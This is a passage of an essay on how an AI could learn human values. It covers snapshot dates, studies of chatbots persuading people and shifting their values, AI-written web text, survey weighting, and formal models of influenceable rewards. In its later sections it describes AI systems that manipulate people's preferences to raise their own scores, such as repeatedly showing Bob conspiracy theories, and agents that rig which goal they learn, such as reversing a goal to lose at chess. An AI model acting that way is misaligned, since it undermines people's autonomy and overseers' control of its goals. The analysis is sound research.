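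Human wants are hard to sort into means and ends. Evolution gave people cravings for water, salt and sugar because these helped their ancestors survive, but the cravings don't depend on that purpose, and dying people still ask for a drink. By the test, such cravings look terminal. Yet people don't protect them as an ideal agent would protect its ends. Many pay hundreds of dollars a month for Ozempic, a drug that weakens appetite, because they want to be healthier or slimmer. The defender of lock-in can reply that health or good looks was the real end and that these people were only making a trade-off. But someone can always name a deeper end afterward, as in the claim that people only ever seek pleasure. An AI that fixes terminal values has to identify them beforehand, and anything it wrongly counts as an end stays fixed.

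Religious people are a harder case. A devout Christian may want to become a better Christian, which includes coming to love things that she doesn't yet love enough. Unless she only wants to stay out of hell, she wants this change in her terminal values for its own sake. The defender allows that someone could value changes in their own terminal values, but thinks that people who claim to are confusing such changes with learning. It is hard to believe that so many religious people are confused in this way. If their wish is real, an AI that locks in their terminal values also locks in a wish to change them.

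The argument would have worked equally well in 1800, when people could have said, correctly, that any change in their terminal values would be a loss by their own standards. A defender can answer that slavery ended because people learned things, so locking in the true terminal values of 1800 would have done no harm. But someone in 1800 would have had to say what those values were, and many slaveholders would have included the supremacy of their own race.

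### How far AI has already changed people

An early snapshot of human values is useful only if AI has not yet changed them. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and experiments show that these conversations can change opinions substantially, at least briefly.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be human or AI, and rated it again. In the first experiment, AI moved people about 13 points further towards its side than a non-political chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation, and ordinary people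 moved them 4.7. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate real money from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when limited to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. So these changes of opinion don't seem to be simply the result of people learning more, which is the kind of change that extrapolation is supposed to respect.

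Most of the effect of a single conversation wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the three policy experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Whether the effects of frequent conversations add up is still unknown, and that matters more for people who consult a chatbot every day.

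Those systems had instructions to persuade, but Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested chatbots that had instructions not to. Two hundred American adults gave advice on three real people's dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city, and filled in a values questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to help them think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

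Compared with people who read AI-written text, those who talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal concerns, mainly power and achievement, and away from concern for others and for tradition. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, and it almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. All three chatbots moved people in the same direction without being asked to influence them. Because the comparison group was also exposed to AI-written text, the study measures the effect of talking to a chatbot and may miss part of AI's total effect.

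A smaller experiment found changes that lasted. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts they had rated above the midpoint and a stricter view of acts they had rated below it. Two weeks later, the average rating for the acts it had defended had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. Among the 26 people who also heard arguments for a stricter view, the average for the acts it had criticized had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed for acts where the chatbot had talked about something else.

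When people answer twice, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle even without persuasion, and the chatbot was pushing people in the same direction. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out as the explanation, but the sample is small and the result needs repeating. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they didn't notice it was trying to persuade them.

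AI doesn't influence everyone in the same way. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, moderates seemed the most open to a chatbot's arguments, while people with more extreme views sometimes held those views more firmly. Chatbots can also change how much people want human company. Experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation, although they made that choice immediately afterwards.

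### Changes in how people speak and write

Because ChatGPT overused certain words, researchers have been able to track AI's influence on language over a longer period. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, searched 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation for these words. They estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, using other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. It later fell 15% below the estimate, perhaps because people had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, but "meticulous" and "boast" stayed above their estimates.

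In an accompanying experiment with 496 people, a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, but warns that AI may only have amplified a trend that was already under way. Yakura and colleagues built a comparison from other words, which makes this less likely in their data. In any case, a person can pick up "meticulous" from a chatbot without any change in what they care about. The podcasts show that people adopt AI's habits of speech even when speaking for themselves, but not whether they also adopt its values.

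Written records have changed more. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Another estimate is that models may have substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences. When a model polishes someone's letter or post, readers may also misjudge what that person thinks, an effect that *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates.

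These texts then become part of the training data for new models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and learn them again from what users then write. It reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new GPT releases, and suggests that the loop could eventually entrench false beliefs in a whole population. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a similar loop that narrows how people express themselves. If either is right, some lock-in could happen before superintelligence and without anyone choosing a reference date.

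On this evidence, AI has probably not changed most people's deeper values much by late 2026. The shifts in policy opinions mostly faded within months, and the shift towards personal concerns had almost vanished one task later. The moral ratings in Hong Kong stayed changed for at least two weeks, but they concerned particular acts, and the chatbot was meant to change them. Still, nobody has tracked heavy users' values over several years, and a slow shift across a whole population would be hard to detect because few unaffected people would be left for comparison.

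### Three possible cut-off dates

A designer who wanted to exclude chatbots entirely would choose a date before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody can now change what people valued then, and language models had written very little of what people published. But algorithms already chose much of what people watched and read, and developers could already build writing assistants that favored particular opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), published three months after ChatGPT's release, found that such an assistant shifted what participants thought about social media. By October 2026, a 2022 snapshot would leave out roughly half a billion people born since and include more than 200 million who had died. It would also be of little use for questions such as whether a chatbot can be a friend, because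 hardly anyone had talked to one good enough to consider.

People today have had that experience, and some of them have thought hard about it. Choosing a present date also lets researchers question the people it covers. They could interview a large sample from every country, face to face and with no AI involved, and ask about copied minds and redesigned children as well as about family and work. For 2022, they have to rely on what people happened to record. The drawback of a present date is that chatbots have already influenced people for several years. The effect so far looks modest on people's values and more serious on their published writing.

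Waiting until the eve of superintelligence would give people the most time to think about what is coming, but it would also expose them to the most capable persuaders. AI can outdo people at some kinds of work long before it becomes superintelligent, and in written conversation it already persuades people better than champion debaters do. In the last years before superintelligence, AI could therefore shape opinion more effectively than any person can. Choosing a future date also gives companies, governments and religious movements time to change people's values before then. And people could identify the eve of superintelligence with confidence only after the superintelligence existed.

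People at a later date would be better informed, but they would also have had more contact with AI, and the same conversations can both inform them and steer their views. Someone who has talked to chatbots for ten years may have a wiser view of them, or may have adopted the view that the chatbots' makers preferred. No choice of date can separate these two effects, because that would require estimating what the person would have thought without the AI, which is the kind of counterfactual that a snapshot was meant to avoid.

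The eve of superintelligence is the weakest of the three dates because a snapshot taken then would lose most of the protection from AI influence that makes snapshots attractive. The choice between 2022 and the present depends largely on the evidence the designer plans to use. An AI that learns values from published text would do better with 2022, and one that learns them from new interviews would do better with the present, if researchers hold the interviews soon.

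## What digital records show about recent values

The argument for a recent snapshot relies on how much people in the 2020s put on record. But if the reference population is everyone alive in 2026, the AI needs evidence about more than eight billion people, many of whom have never written anything it could read.

### Who leaves a record

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and 2 billion don't, according to estimates from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reported in IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). Internet use varies with country income, location, gender and age. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The share is 82% in urban areas and 63% in rural areas, 79% among men and 74%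 among women, and 86% among people aged 15 to 24 and 74% among everyone else.

Even the size of the gap is uncertain. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) lowered the agency's estimate of the number of people offline in 2024 from 2.6 billion to 2.3 billion, a difference nearly as large as the population of the United States.

Many people who are online leave few public records. A farmer who checks the price of maize on his phone and sends voice messages to his brother counts as an internet user, but a web archive probably contains nothing by him. People who are offline appear in other people's records, such as an aid agency's report or a nephew's wedding photographs, but these show them as officials and relatives see them.

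Digital records also cover some languages far better than others. The nonprofit Common Crawl regularly scans the public web and publishes the results, which many developers use to train language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 35.9% of Common Crawl's usable pages in August 2026 were only in English, 25.0% were in English and another language, and 37.3% had no English at all. So about three pages in five contain English, though only about a fifth of the world's people speak it. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have hardly any text online. Someone who speaks Wolof at home and posts in French may leave out whatever she would only discuss in Wolof.

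Among people who do write online, a few write most of the text. Suppose 1,000 people read a town's forum. Ten of them write 100 comments each, 90 write one each, and 900 never comment. The ten wrote 1,000 of the 1,090 comments, or 92%. An AI that takes each comment as evidence of what the town thinks will learn mostly about those ten people, who presumably care more than their neighbours about the topics they comment on most, such as parking.

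Common Crawl also collects only pages that anyone can open. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* says that Common Crawl probably contains too few pages from sites that require a login or payment. The crawl therefore misses much of what people write to their friends and families.

### Reweighting a skewed sample

Pollsters normally correct a sample with too many people of one kind by counting each of those people for less. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population, taken from a census, divided by its share of the sample.

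Suppose an AI is estimating how many adults in a country think that grown children should live with their ageing parents. It finds the views of 1,000 people online, 800 from towns and 200 from villages. According to the census, half of all adults live in towns, 30% live in villages and use the internet, and 20% live in villages and don't use it.

| Group | Share of adults | Share of sample | Weight per person | Share who agree |
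|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 40% |
| Villagers online | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 70% |
| Villagers offline | 20% | 0% | none | unknown |

Without weights, 46% of the sample agree. That figure is too low because townspeople, who are less likely to agree, are overrepresented. The weights correct this for the two groups that have records. Townspeople who agree make up 20% of all adults (half of 40%), and online villagers who agree make up 21% (70% of 30%), for a total of 41%.

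For villagers who are offline, the formula divides 20% by zero, and no weight can help because the sample includes none of them. The national figure is 41% if none of them agree and 61% if all of them do, so the AI can't tell whether most of the country agrees. Reading a billion more posts by the first two groups wouldn't narrow that range.

An analyst would probably assume that offline villagers think like online ones, which gives 55%. The sample contains no evidence for this assumption, though it may be sensible. Villagers without the internet are likely to be older and poorer than those with it, and age and money may well affect what people think about living with their parents. The same problem exists within the groups that do have records. The 70% covers only villagers who posted an opinion, and their answers are weighted as if those who didn't post held the same views.

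Visokay and colleagues had a similar problem with web pages. They wanted to estimate how common AI-written text would be on American government sites if those sites had the same mix of languages, page lengths and prominence as the whole web. But the combinations found on .gov sites made up only 22.5% of that mix, so a statistical model had to predict the rest from other kinds of pages. The researchers warn readers about this. Filling the gap this way is reasonable for web pages, but an AI that did the same for the values of 2 billion people would be acting on views that nobody had checked with them.

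Asking people works much better. If researchers interviewed 200 randomly chosen offline villagers, they would know that group's level of agreement to within about 7 percentage points. Since the group is a fifth of the country, its contribution to the national figure would be uncertain by less than 1.5 points either way, compared with 10 before. But tribes that have never met the outside world, whom Arbital's version of CEV would include, have left no records and can't be interviewed without ending their isolation.

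### What surveys measure and whom they miss

In a probability survey, researchers choose people at random so that every adult has a known chance of being interviewed. The sample can include people without phones, and someone who posts a hundred comments a day still fills in only one questionnaire.

The World Values Survey is the largest survey of this kind on values. Its seventh wave covered 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The questionnaire has 259 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and work. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that each country has more than 1,000 respondents, and that repeated questions keep their earlier translation, so a change in the answers is less likely to come from a change in the wording. Web text has no repeated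 questions to compare. If people write more about religion in one decade than in the one before, they may care more about it, or more religious people may have come online.

A random sample of 1,000 gives a national percentage to within about 3 points, but it contains only about ten members of a minority that makes up 1% of the country. For that group the margin is about 30 points, which is too wide to be much use. The survey's questions are also translated only into languages that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language. The survey leaves out most countries, as well as children and usually people in prisons, hospitals and refugee camps.

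Researchers who pool the answers must choose how to weight them. Each country contributes a broadly similar number of respondents, so someone from a small country counts for far more than someone from India unless researchers adjust for population. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares language models with respondents to the European Social Survey, leaves out that adjustment so that the largest countries don't dominate the results. That is sensible for a study of models, but an AI meant to give every living person equal weight would need the adjustment.

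Researchers also disagree about whether a question measures the same thing everywhere, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose people in two countries rate how important family is to them, and both countries average 9 out of 10. People in one country may be thinking of a spouse and two children, and people in the other of forty relatives with a claim on their wages. An AI that treated the two scores as the same value would misunderstand at least one of the countries.

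*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) uses the World Values Survey to test language models. It acknowledges doubts about how current and representative the data are, and attributes them to the field as a whole. The survey interviews ended in 2022, so the answers have much the same advantages and drawbacks as a 2022 snapshot.

### What people say, do and would endorse

A man might post about his faith, gamble online at night, and badly want to stop. Digital records would show what he says in his posts and what he does with his money, but his wish to stop might appear only in a late-night search for help, or not at all.

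Digital records mostly contain what people say and do, but extrapolation most needs to start from what they would endorse on reflection. An AI that works from bank statements can't tell a man who gambles and wishes he didn't from one who gambles just as much and enjoys it. Ten more years of statements wouldn't help, because the two men's statements would still be the same.

Much of what people care about most leaves few digital traces. A woman may spend six years looking after a father with dementia, and the only digital evidence may be pharmacy receipts and a few short messages to her sister. A quarrel about a film can produce hundreds of thousands of posts over the same period, so the volume of text would make the film seem far more important than the father's care.

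Companies hold private messages, searches and purchase records that would fill some of these gaps, and a designer could try to obtain them. Many people would object, with good reason. If they learned of the plan in advance, they would also write more carefully, so their messages would be weaker evidence of what they think in private.

A survey interviewer can ask the gambler directly whether he wants to stop, but he may give the answer that sounds respectable, and a question with four fixed options leaves him little room to explain. A long conversation with someone he trusts would reveal more, but nobody has held such conversations with a random sample of humanity.

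### Whose answers language models give

Language models provide a partial test of the claim that text is enough, because developers train them on a large part of what people have published. If that text contained everything an AI needed, a model asked to answer a survey the way people in Jordan do should reproduce the range of answers that Jordanians give. The test is only partial because companies train the models further to make them helpful and inoffensive, which also affects their answers.

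*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, compares AI models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with the answers of people in each country studied. It tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B on 13 pairings of a language with a country, such as Arabic with Egypt and Spanish with Colombia. With four kinds of prompt for each model, that makes 21,008 AI answers.

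Other comparisons have found that models' answers lean towards the United States. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 test of ten models against 20 countries. The models mostly gave answers from a cultural middle ground and matched the United States best. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models tend to give American or other Western answers even when researchers ask in another language. Durmus and colleagues found in 2023 that naming a country moves a model's answers only part of the way towards that country's. If 20% of Americans and 80% of Egyptians agreed with a statement, for instance, a model told to answer as an Egyptian might agree half the time. The 2023 study also found that the answers can reproduce stereotypes.

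The lean isn't uniform. One of the studies that *Calibrated to Whom?* reviews found that GPT-4's answers to a standard questionnaire on cultural values matched Chinese values more closely than American or Arab ones. So the result of such a test depends on the model and the questionnaire as well as on the training text.

How closely a model appears to match a country also depends on how researchers score the match. Suppose half of a country answers 1 on a nine-point scale and the other half answers 9, while a model always answers 5. The averages are identical, but nobody in the country holds the model's view. Santurkar and colleagues, who compared models with opinion polls in 2023, used the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the model's answers would have to move to reproduce the country's. In this example the distance is 4, which reveals a mismatch that comparing averages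 would miss.

This kind of failure is serious for value learning because an AI that modeled everyone in the country as holding the middle view would find no conflict to resolve, and a strong minority would have no influence because it wasn't represented. *Aligned but Flattened* examines a trade-off of this sort, between how well a model matches a culture and how much diversity its answers keep.

*Calibrated to Whom?* notes that models' answers can also change with small variations in the prompt, and that models may answer differently when they must pick from a list than when they write freely. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* asks each model its selected questions 20 times under each set of conditions, which averages out some random variation but can't correct a bias that appears every time.

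Some of these failures probably come from the models rather than from the text. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) found that models that reasoned better also matched cultural values better. A superintelligence might infer much more about Jordanians from the same pages than current models do. But the reweighting formula would still contain a zero for any group that had left no pages, and better reasoning would only improve the guess about that group's values.

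### Text that people did not write alone

Since late 2022, an AI that learns human values from the web has also been reading other AI systems' writing. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved in each month from August 2022 to May 2025. By mid-2025, an AI-text detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as written by AI or with its help.

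Estimates for the whole web are lower, because old pages stay online. In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. But only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random selection.

Visokay and colleagues put the share of AI-written pages at about 24% across all languages in August 2026, and at 32.8% for pages only in English. Both studies used Common Crawl and the same detector, so the difference from Pew's 10% is surprisingly large. Much of it may come from how they treated the detector's mistakes. Pew counted the pages the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English pages, left out pages with very little text, and estimated how many AI-written pages the detectors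 had missed and how many human-written ones they had wrongly flagged.

A simplified example with invented error rates shows how much that correction can matter. Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and is known to miss half of AI-written pages and wrongly flag 1% of human-written ones. If *p* is the true share of AI-written pages, the flagged share is 0.5*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.10 gives *p* ≈ 0.18, nearly twice the flagged share.

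AI-written text has spread most on the parts of the web where ordinary people write. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by their links from other sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites, which include those of the Internet Archive and the European Union. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least-connected sites, which belong mainly to small businesses, local groups and private individuals. The share on .gov and .edu sites was about 6%. An AI that relied on official sites to avoid contaminated pages would learn more about institutions and less about ordinary people.

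The contamination would also bias what an AI learned. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate. A value learner that treated AI-written pages as human writing would conclude that people had become more cheerful and more alike. Petitions are especially worrying because people write them to say what they want changed. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that English-language petitions became modestly more positive in tone after the platform offered an AI writing tool.

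AI editing can change a text's message as well as its tone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people revising their own essays make small changes of meaning in many directions, while three language models made larger changes in much the same direction. Even when asked only to correct the grammar, the models frequently altered the writer's conclusion. A text published under a person's name may therefore express an opinion that the person does not hold.

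Discarding every page that AI has touched would remove some of this error, but it would probably also exclude more of the people who write in a second language or find writing hard. They have the most to gain from AI's help and are already scarce in the records. Detectors also aren't reliable enough to judge individual pages. Two versions of Pew's detector agreed on 96% of the same 62,370 pages, but most of those pages were easy cases of human writing. Visokay and colleagues mention that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

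An AI that searches the web for evidence may find even more machine-written text than a random sample of pages would contain. *RAG Collapse* (2026) checked the pages that ChatGPT cited in response to a set of questions. A detector classified 38.9% of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

Archives made before ChatGPT's release avoid most of these problems, which is a good reason to store them separately and keep later text out. The date the archive saved a page matters more than the date printed on it. Anyone can publish an essay today and date it 2015, but an untampered copy of the web from 2019 can't contain that essay. Researchers also need the old archives to test AI-text detectors. Since hardly any AI text existed then, they can treat nearly everything a detector flags as a mistake. In the Pew study, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022.

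Archives from before chatbots contain the least about the people who were already hardest to find. The ITU estimates that the number of internet users grew by about half a billion between 2024 and 2026. People who first went online in those years have only ever posted on a web that already had chatbots.

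## Human values as they would have been without AI

Archives from before late 2022 show what people valued before chatbots, but people would have kept changing their minds even if nobody had built one. A designer can include those changes by using a no-AI baseline. The AI then works out what people would value today, or in 2100, if AI had never influenced them, and acts on that. Parents still raise children and reformers still win people over in that imagined world, so values keep changing, whereas a snapshot would fix them at a single year. The AI also gains nothing by persuading real people, because that doesn't change what they would have wanted without AI.

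Suppose an AI will build a town either a library or a stadium, to open in ten years. The townspeople now value the library at 5 and the stadium at 1. If the AI leaves their tastes alone, by opening day they will value the library at 3 and the stadium at 4. The AI could also run a campaign that raises the value they place on the stadium to 8 without changing how much they value the library. Running the campaign reduces the value of the outcome by 1, whichever set of tastes the AI uses to judge it.

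| Tastes that decide | Library | Stadium | Campaign, then stadium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tastes | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Tastes without AI | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Tastes on opening day | 3 | 4 | 7 |

An AI that follows people's original tastes builds the library, even though people would prefer the stadium by opening day. An AI that follows their opening-day tastes runs the campaign first, because this raises its score from 4 to 7. An AI that follows the tastes people would have had without AI builds the stadium and doesn't run the campaign, because the campaign would lower its score by 1.

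The example simply supplies the tastes in the middle row. A real designer would need some way to find them.

### Which world without AI?

Researchers can't survey people in a world without AI, but over a short period they can sometimes estimate what would have happened there. Yakura and colleagues did this for the word "delve" by comparing its use with that of other words. The method needs a comparison that AI hasn't affected, and after fifty years of superintelligence there may be none. Cultures are also sensitive to accidents. A bullet that misses a politician can change what millions of people care about a generation later, so even an excellent model of society would give a wide range of possible no-AI values.

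The designer also has to say why that world has no AI. A small change, such as a switch that fails on launch day, would only delay it. The engineers would repair the switch overnight, and if they didn't, a competitor might launch a similar system within months. Keeping AI out for a century takes a bigger difference. Perhaps governments banned it. People who would accept such a ban and keep to it for a hundred years are probably more worried about new technology than actual people are, so they would also have different views on genetic engineering. Or perhaps computer chips never became cheap, in which case nobody has a smartphone. Each explanation leads to different values, so the designer's choice of explanation partly determines which values the AI learns.

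A more modest reference would be the values people would have if the AI existed but took care not to influence them. However careful it was, a superintelligence that cured cancer or made food almost free would change what people worried about, and therefore what they asked it for. It could also be careful in many ways, such as refusing to discuss politics or presenting every side at length, and each would lead people to slightly different values, so the AI would still be choosing among possible human values. After a few years, people and the AI would have shaped each other so much that there would be no clear way to work out what people would have valued without it.

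Some influence is easy to recognise because it does harm. An AI could frighten people into agreeing with it, or lie to them about their health to change their habits, and a designer could forbid such harm. But schooling, praise and the choice of what to show people first also shape values, and they needn't harm anyone.

Even a perfectly known baseline would include the effects of manipulation by other people. The town's drift towards the stadium might come from ten years of advertising by a construction company. The townspeople would have had no more control over that advertising than over the AI's campaign, yet the baseline includes the effects of the advertising and excludes those of the campaign.

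The baseline also excludes influence that people are glad of. Suppose an AI tutor teaches reading and mathematics to a girl in a village without a school, and she comes to want to be an engineer. Without AI she would have wanted to marry young and farm, as her mother did, and an AI that followed the baseline would act on that wish instead. This is a serious objection, because the more AI does for people's education, the more of their considered views the baseline excludes.

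Over longer periods, the no-AI world would also contain different people. Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive, so even small changes in daily life soon lead to different children. By 2100, most people in the no-AI world would be people who never existed in the real one, and the AI would be serving real people according to those other people's values. A designer could instead follow only the people alive at launch and work out how each person's values would have changed without AI. But those people would all have died within about a century, and the baseline would then stop changing.

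### A formal model of changing tastes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues model these problems mathematically. The standard model of a decision-making AI is a Markov decision process, in which the AI acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll's group lets the reward function change too. A variable θ represents the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person may score the same event differently after a change of mind. The AI's actions can alter θ as well as the world.

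In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, it loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third. If it plans at least three steps ahead, it will therefore keep showing him conspiracy theories. The researchers also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change can't be reversed. If changing the person's mind raises the average score in the long run, an AI that adds up scores in this way and plans far enough ahead will do it, because the points lost in persuading them become negligible.

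Saying that the AI influenced Bob requires a view of how he would have changed otherwise. The model uses his "natural reward evolution", which gives the probability of each state of mind at each time if the AI always does nothing. This turns the no-AI baseline into a formula:

score = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θ at time *t* if the AI does nothing) × R_θ(what happens at time *t*)

At each step, the AI scores the outcome using every reward function the person might have had by then, and weights each score by the probability of that function. This weighting can reverse the town's result. Suppose the AI is 70% sure that tastes would have drifted towards the stadium and 30% sure that they would have stayed the same. The library scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 and the stadium scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, so the AI builds the library. It builds the stadium only if it is more than 80% sure of the drift, and that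 much confidence is rarely justified when forecasting public taste ten years ahead.

An AI that follows this formula gains nothing by changing the tastes used to score it, but it may still change people while pursuing a high score. In an example Carroll's group adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet he hates it, and scores each step at −10. Without the AI, he would never have tried being a poet and would still want to be one. The no-AI baseline uses those values, so under it the AI should make him a poet and keep him one.

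Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others, and all eight have weaknesses.

| Whose scores count | How the objective can fail |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by changing people so that they give higher scores |
| The person's at the end | The AI gains by any manipulation that leaves the person satisfied |
| The person's at the start | The AI may lock in the starting values or make the person miserable later |
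| Those the person would have had without AI | The AI ignores improvements it made possible, and may still change people, as with Derek |
| The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the natural course of change alone | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The person's right now, with no planning ahead | The AI is less useful and may still use quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set of values that the designer considers correct, as in CEV | The designer has to choose it, and the AI may still change people |
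| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may prefer the AI to do nothing | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

The second part of the last objective removes any option if another scores higher under at least one set of tastes and no lower under the rest. The objective works quite well in the town. Suppose the town gets neither building if the AI does nothing, and everyone scores that outcome at 0. Both buildings pass because they score above 0 under the original, drifted and persuaded tastes. The second part removes the campaign, because the same stadium scores higher under every set of tastes without the cost of the campaign. But the AI still can't choose between the buildings, because the original tastes favour the library and the drifted tastes favour the stadium. In Bob's case, the AI can only do nothing.

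Three of the eight objectives depend on what it means for the AI to do nothing, which Carroll's group admits is hard to define in practice. If an AI runs a city's power supply, doing nothing could mean a blackout. Doing nothing also differs from never having existed. For example, a student who knows that an idle superintelligence could solve any problem in mathematics may lose interest in the subject.

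The mathematics can't determine which changes are legitimate either. Suppose Bob's AI urges him to exercise, which he hates at first and comes to love. The numbers could be the same as before, but many people would approve of the influence in this case.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that how well an AI satisfies people's expressed preferences can't show whether it respects their agency or shapes what they want. In the town, residents surveyed on opening day would rate their satisfaction with the stadium 8 after a campaign and 4 without one, so the AI that manipulated them would look better.

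### Learning that the AI cannot steer

Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) studies agents that have a motive to steer which values they learn. It explains when this is a problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two standards for how an AI learns a goal. A learning process is unriggable if the AI's actions can't change, on average, which goal it will learn. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still let the AI influence which goal it learns.

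Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and scores 10, while medicine scores 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing a parent means choosing a career, so the process is riggable. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one only reveals their shared view, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent they ask, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

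The difference between the two standards can matter a lot. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it will want its opponent to win. It has an even chance of wanting white to win whether or not it reverses the goal, so the process is unriggable. But the AI reverses its goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

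Armstrong's group uses an example about an envelope to explain how to make any such process uninfluenceable. If someone tells an AI to pursue the goal that was in an envelope an hour ago, the AI can't change the goal. If the instruction refers to the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour, the AI can write the goal itself. If it refers to the goal that would have been there in an hour had nobody turned the AI on, the AI can write a note, but the note won't affect the goal. The first instruction is like a snapshot, and the third is a no-AI baseline.

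Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid. An agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her.

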